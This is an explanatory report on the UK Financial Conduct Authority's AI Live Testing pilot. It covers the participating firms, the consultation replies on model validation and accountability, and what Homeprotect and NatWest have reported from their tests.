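# The second cohort of the FCA's AI Live Testing programme

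## The April 2026 announcement and the rules behind it

AI Live Testing is a voluntary pilot in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms and markets, supports firms while they run artificial intelligence (AI) applications on real customers and in live markets. The FCA admits firms in cohorts, the first of which began in October 2025. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, announced the second on 21 April 2026 in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, a speech at the IFGS conference during UK FinTech Week.

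The FCA (2026) listed the second cohort's eight members in a press release: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows, its pensions and investment business), Palindrome and UBS. Barclays and UBS are international banks, Experian is a credit reference agency, and GoCardless collects payments directly from bank accounts. Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI systems, is the FCA's technical partner in the pilot.

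Some of the applications deal with consumers and others serve businesses. The FCA named five kinds of use without matching them to firms:

- targeted support for investments, a regulated service that suggests products or actions to groups of customers with common characteristics and stops short of full personal advice
- credit score insights for consumers
- agentic payments, which an AI agent starts or completes on a customer's behalf
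- detection of money laundering
- "know your customer" checks, through which a firm establishes a client's identity and background

The technology varies as much as the uses. Some firms are working with agentic AI, which plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Others use small language models, which need less computing power than the models behind the best-known chatbots, or neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

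Applications for the cohort opened in January 2026. The firms were to start testing in April and finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, somewhat later than it had intended. No overall results are available yet.

The FCA described all eight firms as new, but Scottish Widows was also one of the seven firms in the first cohort, according to the FCA's December 2025 announcement and the notes to the April release. The two cohorts therefore fill fifteen places with fourteen firms. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued in January 2026, ties a firm's participation to a particular AI use case, so a firm could in principle return with a different one and count as a new entrant, which may explain the FCA's wording.

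### The FCA and its objectives

The FCA took over from the Financial Services Authority on 1 April 2013. It says it regulates the conduct of around 42,000 businesses. Its funding comes from the fees it charges them, and it answers to the Treasury and Parliament. A separate body, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), supervises the financial soundness of about 1,500 banks, insurers and major investment firms. Both bodies regulate banks such as Barclays, but only the FCA runs AI Live Testing.

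The FCA's overall task is to make sure that financial markets function well. Its three operational objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of markets, and promote competition in consumers' interests. Parliament added a secondary objective in section 25 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*, in force since 29 August 2023. The FCA must also facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, "including in particular the financial services sector", and its growth in the medium to long term. This duty applies only "so far as reasonably possible" and is subject to international standards.

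The FCA pursues its secondary objective, growth and competitiveness, in the course of advancing its main objectives, and only when it makes rules, issues general guidance or settles general policy. The FCA's *Our secondary objective* explains that the growth objective does not apply to individual decisions on authorisation, supervision or enforcement. So the FCA has to weigh growth when it decides whether to write rules for AI, but the objective has no bearing on whether it takes action against a firm whose AI tool harms customers.

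To enter AI Live Testing, an applicant has to show that its use of AI is likely to further at least one of the FCA's operational objectives and could contribute to UK economic growth.

### Principles in place of AI rules

UK financial regulation is largely "principles-based". The regulator sets a broad standard or outcome, and each firm works out how to meet it. A prescriptive regime would instead specify the steps, such as the tests a credit-scoring model must pass before a lender may use it. The FCA prefers the principles-based approach for AI because, it argues, firms need to be able to adapt as technology and markets change.

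A firm with an AI tool has to work out how existing rules apply to it. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as mapping each use of AI onto familiar areas of regulation: consumer outcomes, accountability, systems and controls, outsourcing and operational resilience. The mapping can be indirect, as it is for explainability. Another law firm, TLT, notes in *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI* that the FCA accepts its framework does not specifically address whether an AI system's workings must be transparent. A lender deciding how much to tell a rejected applicant about the model behind the decision must therefore reason from a general obligation to act in good faith towards retail customers. Where that obligation does not apply, the lender must rely on Principle 7 of the FCA's Principles for Businesses, which requires firms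 to communicate in a way that is "clear, fair and not misleading". Data protection law adds a separate duty to tell people about automated decision-making.

The obligation of good faith is part of the Consumer Duty, the FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* summarises the four areas it covers. Products must be fit for purpose and aimed at the right people, prices must represent fair value, communications must be clear and timely, and customers must be able to get effective support for as long as they hold the product. Firms must also monitor whether customers get good outcomes in practice. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports on an FCA review of this monitoring.

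This means that a firm that replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot has to check that vulnerable customers, who may need a more tailored response than the software gives, do not end up worse off. The law firm Linklaters raises that risk in *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*, and also warns that a model's built-in assumptions could disadvantage one part of a firm's market. AI can also help a firm comply. The FCA has cited as good practice a tool that reviews call recordings for signs that a customer may be vulnerable.

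The other main support is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which makes named managers personally accountable for their areas of a business. They must be able to show that they understood and controlled the risks. If a bank lets an AI model decide which transactions to flag as possible money laundering, the senior manager for that area needs to understand the model's failures well enough to put controls in place, and may have to answer personally if those controls are missing. *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), by the law firm HCR Law, reports that some in the industry call this unduly burdensome for systems that managers do not fully understand. The FCA regards it as a reasonable expectation.

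Parts of the SM&CR are about to change for reasons that have little to do with AI. A bill introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026 would remove the certification half of the regime, which covers staff below the most senior level, from primary legislation. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), it would also let firms notify the FCA of some senior appointments that now need advance approval. Senior managers' accountability for AI looks set to survive. The Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in retail finance that the FCA launched in January 2026, left both the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty as they are. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the FCA will clarify how each applies to AI that acts autonomously.

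Broad standards let a firm choose its own methods, but it may choose wrongly. A firm that breaches a high-level principle can face enforcement action and a fine even if no detailed rule specified what it should have done. For this reason, *The FCA's refusal to regulate AI is pushing the problem onto City*, an opinion piece in City AM, calls the regulator's practical expectations opaque. AI Live Testing is partly a response to that uncertainty, since it lets a firm ask the FCA questions about a real application before and during launch.

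### The January 2025 commitment

The FCA had decided to rely on existing rules for AI before it proposed AI Live Testing. On 24 December 2024 the government wrote to the regulator asking what it could do for economic growth. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, replied to the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, on 16 January 2025 with a long list of measures, which the FCA published as *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025). One was to "avoid additional regulations for AI by relying on existing frameworks".

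The line is one item in a list of digital measures, alongside pension dashboards and better credit information. Rathi presented it as part of the FCA's existing plans for that year, separate from the new steps he offered in response to the government's request. It stated the regulator's own policy and could not stop Parliament from legislating on AI. The FCA has nonetheless treated it as a standing position. It cited the letter in its press releases on both cohorts, and in April 2026 Rusu summarised the policy as "no new rules".

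Rathi warned that more risk-taking under the package would mean some failures and that the FCA would "not stop all harm". He suggested that agreed measures of "tolerable failures" might help. Reuters made the warning its headline the next day: *UK finance regulator warns government over 'harm' from reduced regulation* (Reggiori Wilkes and James, 2025). Rathi was writing about mortgages, listings and much else besides AI, but the same trade-off applies to a programme that puts new AI applications in front of real customers. It helps to explain why the FCA wants to be closely involved when firms do so.

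The FCA decided against new rules and has relied instead on practical support and published examples. Rusu promised in April that the regulator would use what it had learned from firms to describe good and poor practice. It did so in *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October.

### Three services for different stages

The FCA runs several testing services with similar names, which press coverage sometimes confuses. The oldest is the Regulatory Sandbox, in which firms try out new financial products on a limited scale, whether or not the products use AI. For its first cohort, in July 2016, 69 firms applied and the FCA accepted 24, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request.

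The two services designed for AI, the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing, belong to the AI Lab, which the FCA launched in October 2024. They provide most of the AI Lab's practical help. The AI Lab also includes a showcase for AI projects and an exercise to collect firms' views.

| Service | First cohort | Stage of the product | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Sandbox | July 2016 | A new financial product, with or without AI | A trial on a limited scale |
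| Supercharged Sandbox | September 2025 | An AI idea at the experimental stage | Computing power, synthetic data, AI tools and mentors |
| AI Live Testing | October 2025 | A mature AI proof of concept, close to launch | Regulatory and technical support while the application runs with real customers |

The FCA announced the Supercharged Sandbox in June 2025 as an enhancement of its existing Digital Sandbox, with the chip maker Nvidia as a partner (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA announces launch of Supercharged Sandbox*, 2025). Participants work in a secure cloud environment, where they can train and run large models and test them on synthetic data, which imitates real financial records without exposing anyone's account.

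Applications to the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox rose from 132 for the first intake to 199 for the second, according to the regulator's *Supercharged Sandbox* page. The FCA accepted 22 applicants for the first and 21 for the second, so the acceptance rate fell from one in six to roughly one in ten. The second intake runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026. The AI company Anthropic supplies this group with its model Claude and the tools Claude Code and Claude Cowork to speed up development. One member, the payments company TrueLayer, is testing how AI agents can start and complete bank payments for consumers, according to its communications director (Russell, 2026, *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments*).

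Rusu said in April that firms had told the FCA its AI Lab helped them cut development time from a year to three months. She did not say how many firms reported this or how they measured it, so the figure is best read as a testimonial. A place in the Supercharged Sandbox also does not mean the FCA has approved a product.

The FCA wants applicants for AI Live Testing that already have a working proof of concept, have done some testing and plan to launch within a few months. Ed Towers, head of the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, says in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the aim is to move firms past "POC paralysis", the habit of running one pilot after another without putting a product into use. Firms go through three phases, the last in the live market.

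A firm's needs at that point are more legal than technical. An earlier guide for applicants, the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* (2025), gives the Supercharged Sandbox a "technical focus" and AI Live Testing a "governance focus". It lists "regulatory comfort", meaning assurance about how the rules apply to the firm's own case, among the things the live stage offers. Under the terms of reference, the FCA may give individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement. The FCA does not audit the application, certify it or vouch for its compliance with other legal frameworks.

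These stages apply to products more than to firms, so one company can have customers using one application while it experiments with another. Scottish Widows, for example, was already in both cohorts of AI Live Testing when it joined the Supercharged Sandbox in July 2026.

### Why the FCA tests systems and not models

Towers writes that people often ask the FCA whether it is testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI companies train and many businesses build on. The FCA's answer depends on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system. The model is the trained software that turns an input into an output. The FCA uses "system" to mean the model together with the setting in which the firm uses it, the main risks in that setting, the firm's governance and human oversight, its evaluation methods, and the controls on the model's inputs and outputs.

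Suppose two firms license the same language model. One uses it to help employees search internal policy documents, and the other uses it to explain investment options to savers. A wrong answer wastes a few minutes at the first firm, but at the second it could lead a customer to lose part of their pension. The second firm can reduce that risk without changing the model, for example by blocking questions that call for personal advice, checking each answer against approved product information, or passing doubtful cases to staff. It also has to choose what to measure, since a model can score well on a general test of accuracy and still mislead the least experienced savers.

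Towers says the reason for testing the system is that the risks and benefits of an AI application can only be understood in its specific use, at the level of the firm that deploys it. Testing the system also fits existing law, because the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR place obligations on financial firms and their managers, who control the setting, oversight and safeguards even when another company built the model.

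The approach is limited because one firm's findings do not fully apply to another. A good result for one investment tool is little evidence of how a rival tool built on the same model with weaker controls would perform. A flaw in a model that dozens of firms share may also be hard to spot from inside any one of them. The FCA partly addresses this by discussing with each firm the application's effects on the wider financial system "where relevant", but each test follows only one application in one firm.

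## The 2025 proposal and the replies to it

The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025, three months after telling the Prime Minister that it would rely on existing rules for AI. In *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), a consultation document that it calls an Engagement Paper, the FCA argued that UK financial firms had taken up AI quickly but used most of it internally, where it brought consumers little direct benefit. The pilot would help firms take a proof of concept, a working version not yet in normal use, into live markets.

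### Wide use, mostly behind the scenes

The figures came from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published in November 2024. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The most common use was streamlining internal processes (41% of firms), followed by cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high. Materiality can include the number of customers a model affects and its importance to the business. Fifty of the respondents were UK banks, so the survey is a better guide to banking than to, say, small investment advisers.

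The FCA interpreted this pattern as caution. In *AI for growth*, the speech that launched the proposal, Rusu (2025) asked "what's holding firms back?" She said heads of innovation and chief AI officers had been contacting the FCA to ask whether they could use AI in consumer-facing applications, and her answer was yes. If firms were avoiding something the rules already allowed, closer contact with the regulator might be enough to change their minds.

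The survey only partly supports that diagnosis. It found that 81% of firms saw the safety, security and robustness of AI models as a constraint, large or small, and the same share named a shortage of skills. Fewer firms, 49%, named the Consumer Duty and other FCA conduct rules, and only 13% said the Duty was unclear. Data protection was the most common regulatory constraint, at 62%. A programme that offers firms testing expertise can help with robustness but cannot do much about recruitment. The FCA also left compliance with other bodies' frameworks out of the pilot.

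A newer edition of the survey, published on 26 October 2026, shows a similar pattern. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of 196 firms now use AI. The Bank and the FCA cautioned against direct comparison with the earlier edition because the respondents and scope had changed. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 16% used them for automated communication with customers. AI Live Testing has room for so few firms that it could hardly have changed these figures by itself.

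### Six questions and four exclusions

The FCA wanted to work through six questions with participating firms:

- what checks on a model's inputs and outputs would give confidence that its results are likely to meet regulatory expectations
- how to judge whether a model is robust enough, by which measures, and how firms should monitor this
- what it means for a model's use in financial markets if its output is unexplainable or not robust enough
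- how to measure a model's bias, and how much of it a firm should remove for a given use
- how the technology may affect consumers, including vulnerable ones
- what processes a firm has for dealing with poor or unintended outcomes

The opening question concerns input-output validation, in which a tester feeds many cases to a model and compares the results with the expected ones, without needing to know how the model reached them. A traditional loan scorecard, which adds points for steady income and deducts them for missed payments, hardly needs this testing because a reviewer can read the reason for a refusal from the score, which nobody can do with a large language model. The FCA therefore limited its questions to "advanced" models, as distinct from traditional statistical ones, and illustrated them with a lender's model for credit decisions.

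How far output tests can be relied on depends on the answer to the question about unexplainable models. Some respondents thought that reliable and consistently beneficial outcomes might be enough assurance, even when nobody can follow the model's workings step by step. That would suit a regulator concerned mainly with outcomes, but respondents also pointed out that a firm may have to produce evidence of how its AI reached a decision, for example under data protection law.

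The paper excluded AI auditing, certification, compliance with other regulatory frameworks, and questions of corporate governance. The FCA called the pilot "exploratory", and participants could not receive a certificate to show customers or investors. In return for the FCA's support, participants had to act in good faith, share their testing documents and monitoring data, and watch the application closely while it ran.

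### Sixty-seven replies

The FCA asked what stopped firms from putting AI models into live use, whether the pilot would help, and whether they had anything to add. It received 67 replies and published its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (FS25/5) on 9 September 2025.

FS25/5 reports what respondents thought. The FCA states near the start that the document does not set out its own views or policy on AI, and that where possible it used the respondents' wording in shortened form. For instance, a sentence about the flaws of the accountability regime is a complaint from respondents that the FCA did not endorse. The FCA itself commits only to going ahead with the pilot, running two cohorts, publishing an evaluation and considering the suggestions in more detail.

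Fifteen of the 67 replies came from firms that the FCA regulates, including high street and challenger banks, insurers, wealth managers and payment companies. The other 52 came from consultancies, AI specialists, start-ups, trade associations, universities, civil society groups, large technology companies and firms that sell compliance technology. Thirty-four respondents let the FCA publish their names. They include NatWest, Royal & Sun Alliance, the trade body UK Finance and the Royal Statistical Society, as well as Palindrome, which later joined the second cohort, and Advai, which became the FCA's technical partner.

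This mix affects how the results should be read, because a company that sells AI testing has a commercial interest in a regulator that asks for more of it. The FCA did not say how many respondents held each opinion, using only words such as "many", "some" and "a few", and it rarely indicated whether a point came from a bank or a supplier. MLex's *Standardized AI benchmarks are needed ahead of testing* (2025), a news summary from the day of publication, attributed the demand for benchmarks to "UK finance firms". FS25/5 attributes it to "some" respondents without stating their type, and they did not make benchmarks a condition for starting the testing.

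The replies could influence how the pilot worked but had little chance of affecting whether it took place. They were due by 13 June 2025, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) web page. The regulator opened applications for the first cohort on 9 July, two months before it published its summary of the replies.

Respondents welcomed the plan. Many firms reported "PoC paralysis", in which proofs of concept stall before launch, the problem the pilot is meant to solve. They blamed it on uncertainty about the rules, a lack of skills and similar problems. Some firms also hesitated to be the first to use AI in a sensitive area. These accounts are consistent with the survey's findings on internal use, but neither document includes a count of stalled projects, and some proofs of concept presumably stall because they were not worth launching.

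### When is a model ready?

Almost all respondents pointed out that AI systems are probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs. A conventional program that passes a test once will usually pass it again, but a language model may not, so the tester has to repeat the question and estimate how often the model gets it wrong.

Suppose a savings chatbot misstates a withdrawal penalty in one of every 200 answers. A tester who asks about the penalty 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no mistake, and needs about 600 attempts at that one question to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Respondents said it was hard to decide how much testing was enough and that the cost of validating each model was significant.

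A firm that knows its error rate still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy in predicting an outcome is enough or whether it should be 95%, and how the answer should vary by use. Over 100,000 decisions, the difference is 5,000 mistakes. That may be tolerable for an internal search tool, but small deviations can have disproportionate effects on people in credit decisions, financial advice and fraud detection, which respondents called high-impact areas.

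Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. Respondents therefore asked which metrics define the right outcome. In the Bank of England survey, 88% of firms using AI reported monitoring accuracy or related measures, such as recall, the share of real cases that a model catches. Fewer firms (72%) reported monitoring robustness and stability.

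Technical teams often compare a model with the people who do the job now instead of choosing a numerical threshold. Respondents asked whether equalling a human is good enough or whether a model has to be significantly better. One firm reported anecdotally that AI is expected to be perfect or nearly so, even where it would already outperform staff. Holding back a better model until it meets that standard leaves customers exposed to the staff's mistakes. There is still a reason to require more than parity, because a single model can repeat one mistake for every applicant with an unusual kind of income until somebody notices, whereas ten loan officers tend to make different mistakes.

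A test result describes the model only at the time of the test. Respondents said "data drift" was a current problem. It occurs when the data a model meets in use moves away from the data it learned from, and it can make the model's performance increasingly erratic. For example, a model that learned to predict missed payments when interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers after rates rise. Some respondents also wanted firms to track "outcome drift", meaning changes in who gets accepted, denied or flagged, because a model's effects on customers can change even when its technical scores don't. DIGIT reported that 94% of the firms that answered the 2026 survey in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

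Respondents disagreed about how far validation can help. A few saw a conflict between using the more capable models and evaluating them adequately. Others cautioned that a model can behave very differently in actual use than it did in earlier tests, even tests it passed. This is the best technical argument for a live pilot, since some faults appear only with real customers and real data.

A few respondents observed that firms usually evaluate a model in a single setting but increasingly chain models together, so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If each agent is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, a chain of three agents is right only about 86% of the time, and a chain of five about 77%. Testing each agent separately would not show how they behave together, and these respondents wanted validation to cover the agents' interactions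 as well.

Few people raised the point in 2025, but it is relevant to the second cohort, which includes agentic payments. In the 2026 survey, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive activities such as starting payments or executing trades. The firms testing such payments therefore have few examples from their peers to learn from.

### Opaque suppliers and nervous managers

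A firm can run these tests more easily on a model it built than on one it bought. Respondents said that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to give details of their algorithms, known biases in the training data or margins of error. Suppliers also embed AI in other products, and they continuously make changes to large models that users cannot see, so a firm may no longer be running the version it validated.

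A firm that buys an AI model from a supplier keeps the legal risk. Respondents worried that the FCA might later decide that a firm had done too little to evaluate the model, and that it was unclear who would be liable for the results. Regulated firms were attracted to small AI companies by their ideas, but not by their governance or operational resilience. A few respondents asked the FCA to use AI Live Testing to work out what a firm's responsibilities are when its supplier will not disclose enough.

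According to FS25/5, some of these respondents said that firms tend to rely only on internal models, because they can inspect them. Survey data suggest that this is not true of the sector as a whole. Third parties supplied a third of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. By 2026 they supplied 39% of reported systems, and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material. In 2024, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI in their operations, largely because of third-party models.

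Questions about who is accountable for a model can delay its launch within a firm. A few respondents blamed the SM&CR, which expects senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent failures, because they found it unclear what that means for AI. Managers therefore feared "personal repercussions" and hesitated, especially over more advanced models. They have an incentive to be cautious because the regulator may require them to defend approving a model that goes wrong, but they rarely have to explain rejecting a useful one.

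In April 2025, Rusu had cited the same regime as a reason not to write new rules, saying that the SM&CR and the Consumer Duty gave the FCA "enough regulatory bite". The regime relies partly on managers' fear of personal consequences, so some hesitation is a sign that it works. Hesitation becomes a problem when managers reject safe applications because they cannot tell which precautions would satisfy the regulator. The replies do not show how common this is, since only a few mentioned it.

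Respondents also reported confusion about who looks after a model once it is running. A possible reason is that most firms in the 2024 survey reported three or more accountable people or bodies, although 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person for their AI framework.

### What respondents asked for and what they got

The FCA issued revised terms of reference for the pilot in January 2026, four months after FS25/5. They partly meet the requests about support for individual firms but do not address most of the proposals for shared infrastructure or legal protection.

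| Request in the 2025 replies | Position in the January 2026 terms |
|---|---|
| Clarity on how existing rules apply | Met for participants, case by case |
| Help with governance and accountability | Met for participants |
| Monitoring focused on outcomes | Met for participants |
| Shared lessons, including anonymised case studies | Partly met: an evaluation report, with no promise of case studies |
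| Full assurance and validation of AI by the FCA | Not met: the terms exclude auditing and technical certification |
| Standard performance benchmarks | No mention |
| A repository for AI incidents | No mention |
| Safe harbour for firms that disclose failures | No mention |
| Separation from supervision | No mention |
| Links with American and Singaporean testing frameworks | No mention; the April 2025 paper had ruled out seeking alignment |

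The clearest change is in corporate governance, which the 2025 paper had excluded from the pilot. In the 2026 terms, the FCA dropped that exclusion and listed governance arrangements, accountability and the role of human oversight among the subjects it discusses with participants. Senior managers at participating firms can now raise concerns about these subjects directly with the regulator. However, the terms do not define "reasonable steps", so managers at other firms gained nothing from the change.

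Other firms had to wait for the October 2026 guidance, which covers governance, accountability, the Consumer Duty and operational resilience. More than a year after FS25/5, firms still "found it challenging" to see how existing rules apply to AI in untested situations, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

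Most respondents wanted the FCA to promote shared learning, and there were repeated calls for it to publicise successes from the pilot. One respondent remarked that firms are "often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice". The FCA (2026) moved in that direction on 19 November by launching a platform that collects real-world examples of AI adoption from across financial services. These examples are useful to firms looking for ideas, but firms trying to avoid mistakes would learn more from detailed accounts of what went wrong in testing, which companies have less reason to volunteer.

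Supporters of benchmarks wanted the FCA to broker standard performance measures for finance and add anonymised data on the range of results that firms achieve in similar uses. A bank whose fraud model catches 90% of cases could then see whether its peers manage 95%. In April 2025 the FCA had itself mentioned "potential frameworks or benchmarks" as a subject for the pilot. The matching sentence in the 2026 terms refers only to "potential frameworks", and each firm's metrics are worked out in discussion of its own application. This is consistent with the FCA's view that risks depend on how a firm uses a model. It also means that performance is assessed one firm at a time, with no published figure for others to consult.

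Some respondents wanted firms to send anonymised performance data to an "AI Incident Reporting Repository" that the FCA would monitor. Its main advantage is that it could reveal shared faults that no single firm is well placed to spot. Under the 2026 terms the FCA may ask participants for monitoring information, but there are so few participants that this covers far less of the sector than a sector-wide repository would.

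The two remaining requests address the fear that a firm might reveal a fault to get help and then face action over it. A small number of firms proposed a safe harbour, under which a participant that shared its findings, including failures, would receive "proportionate regulatory comfort". Respondents also stressed that a firm's dealings with AI Live Testing should be separate from its dealings with FCA supervisors, who check whether it complies with the rules. When the FCA (2025) announced the consultation, it quoted Rusu promising firms "a safe space to test", and these respondents wanted to know how far firms would be protected.

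The 2026 terms do not specify whether supervisors or enforcement staff inside the FCA may see or use what a firm discloses. Applicants must be willing to share their findings openly with the FCA and Advai, and the FCA may end a firm's participation at its "absolute discretion". It undertakes to treat confidential information as confidential, in line with its legal obligations, and to seek approval before sharing it externally. Individual guidance or a waiver can reassure a firm about a problem it has foreseen, but not about an unexpected failure in the middle of a test.

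The FCA has reasons to be wary of promising more. Live tests involve real customers, whom the FCA has a duty to protect, so it could hardly agree to ignore evidence that an application had harmed them. Complete separation would also defeat one purpose of the pilot, which is to inform the FCA's "regulatory and supervisory approach" to AI. At the launch, Rusu described the testing as a partnership "between firms and supervisors", though she may have meant the regulator's staff in general. The FCA could pass general lessons to its supervisors but withhold a firm's own results unless customers had suffered harm. The terms neither offer this arrangement nor rule it out.

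The lack of a safe harbour has become a more pressing issue since 2025, because Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look harder at firms' use of AI. Eight firms still joined the second cohort without one, but its absence may affect how candidly they report what goes wrong.

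## The first cohort, October 2025

The FCA opened applications for AI Live Testing on 9 July 2025 and moved the closing date twice. The original deadline was 20 August, with decisions due by mid-September (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). A later invitation gave a deadline of 5 September (FCA, 2025), and the final deadline was 15 September. The FCA had published its summary of the consultation replies six days before that, so late applicants could read about other firms' difficulties before describing their own.

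Work with the chosen firms began in October, and the FCA announced their names on 3 December. It planned two cohorts of five to ten firms, each testing for about six months, and said the pilot could become a permanent service if it went well. The FCA first expected to open applications for the second cohort in autumn 2025, then before the end of the year, but did not open them until 19 January 2026.

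### Fifty-two applications for seven places

The FCA received 52 applications and accepted seven firms. Its *Reference Case Number* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, breaks the applications down by sector.

| Sector declared by the applicant | Applications |
|---|---|
| Compliance technology ("RegTech") | 17 |
| Consumer investment advice and distribution | 14 |
| Cross-sector and other | 7 |
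| Digital lending | 4 |
| Insurance | 4 |
| Digital banking | 2 |
| Fund and investment management | 2 |
| Payments | 1 |
| Retail and corporate banking | 1 |

Applicants chose their own labels and the FCA did not check them, so the table is only a rough guide. For example, only one applicant chose retail and corporate banking, but the cohort includes both NatWest and Santander, so at least one of them must have chosen another label.

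A third of the applications were in compliance technology, where many companies sell software to financial firms and have no retail customers. At least six of the seven successful firms sell financial products directly to the public. That may reflect the purpose of the pilot, since a software supplier would first need a client willing to try its product on real customers.

### The seven firms and their uses

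The FCA named these participants:

- Gain Credit, a consumer lender that trades as Lending Stream
- Homeprotect, the home insurance business of the Avantia Group
- Monzo, a bank that operates mainly through a mobile app
- NatWest, a high street bank
- Santander, the British arm of a Spanish banking group
- Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group
- Snorkl, whose business the FCA did not describe

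According to the FCA, many of the applications were for retail customers. Some were meant to support debt resolution or provide financial advice. Others were meant to improve customer engagement, streamline complaints handling, or help people make better decisions about spending and saving.

The risks differ considerably between these uses. A complaints tool that sends a letter to the wrong department causes a delay, which staff can fix. A debt tool that proposes an unaffordable repayment plan could leave a borrower short of money for rent, and the borrower may not realise the plan was poor.

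The FCA did not say which firm tested which use, so its announcement does not show what Monzo, Santander or Scottish Widows tested in this round. Snorkl and Gain Credit appear to have published nothing about their tests.

Debt resolution would suit Gain Credit's business, though this is only a guess. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6095950* concerns a £700 loan from the company, repayable in six monthly instalments. The borrower complained of receiving missed-payment letters after agreeing a break in repayments. Any automated debt service has to prevent this problem, though nothing connects the complaint with AI. An assistant might correctly agree to a payment break and still fail the customer if the software that sends the letters has no record of it.

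### What Homeprotect has reported

Avantia has published the most detail about its AI. Its claims tool, Holmes, uses Google's Gemini models to analyse the documents and other data in a home insurance claim. It recommends whether the policy covers the loss, how much to pay and what to do next. It also alerts claims handlers to possible fraud.

Holmes is probably the application that Homeprotect brought to the FCA. ECI Partners' *Avantia announces record turnover and eighth consecutive year of double-digit growth* (2026), a notice from one of Avantia's investors, calls the firm's selection for AI Live Testing "regulatory recognition" for Holmes. This overstates what selection means, because the FCA does not certify participants' applications. The FCA's list of uses does not include insurance claims, but the FCA did not present the list as complete.

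ECI Partners reports that Avantia's Holmes calculates payments with 98% accuracy and makes recommendations that improve customer outcomes in around half of cases. Avantia also more than doubled its fraud detection rate during 2025. Insurance Edge's *Avantia Group Teams Up With Google Cloud* (2026) reports a "sixfold improvement in fraud detection accuracy" from trials in the second quarter of 2025.

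These figures provide little information about AI Live Testing. The trials ended before the FCA opened applications, and it started work with the first cohort nine months into 2025. Holmes was therefore already a working product with its own track record when it entered the programme.

The fraud figures are also hard to interpret. If "accuracy" means the share of all claims that Holmes classifies correctly, it could rise sixfold only if it started below 17%, far worse than tossing a coin. Avantia may instead mean the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent. If that share rose from 5% to 30%, for instance, 70% of flagged claims would still be honest. Neither announcement gives the number of honest customers Holmes wrongly flags, which a regulator concerned with consumer outcomes would want to know.

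In August 2026 Avantia launched Lyra, an agentic system that coordinates Holmes and other AI tools. Holmes processes individual interactions, whereas Lyra retains information across claims and checks for inconsistencies over time. According to Insurance Edge's *Avantia Launches Lyra; Agentic AI Orchestrator* (2026), a human operator continuously monitors Lyra and people make the final decision on every claim.

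Lyra's memory may help it catch organised fraud, but if Lyra wrongly records something as suspicious, the error could count against the same customer in a later claim. Tests of Holmes alone would not reveal this risk. Avantia mentions its place in AI Live Testing in its launch announcement but does not say that Lyra has been part of the tests.

Avantia's rule that people make the final decisions may be stricter than the FCA requires. Mark Eastham, its chief executive, said in Insurance Post's *Inside FCA's AI test* that the regulator does not mind models making decisions as long as firms meet certain conditions. This is Eastham's account of the FCA's view, and a firm could not rely on it as it could on individual guidance.

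### What NatWest has reported

NatWest is testing an agentic AI system. In May 2026 NatWest Group wrote that it would use "production-like environments" and monitoring data to assess the system's benefits as it sought to move from testing to live use. These environments imitate a company's working systems, so staff can test software under realistic conditions before it can affect anyone's account. NatWest was still at this stage seven months after the cohort began, although the FCA had expected each cohort to take about six months.

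The FCA allowed for differences between applications, and an agent that can take actions needs more checks than a program that only drafts text, so the delay does not necessarily mean that something went wrong. NatWest said the lessons from testing would inform its approach to governance, AI ethics, AI management and operational resilience. It has not reported any performance figures from the programme.

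The bank has other agentic projects that could easily be confused with this one. NatWest Group is trying out Cora Spending Chat, which gives customers insights into their spending through Cora, the bank's digital assistant, with a limited number of customers in its mobile app. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* also describes a planned service that would let customers report and resolve fraud by talking to Cora. Spending Chat resembles one of the uses on the FCA's list, but that does not establish that it is the system in AI Live Testing.

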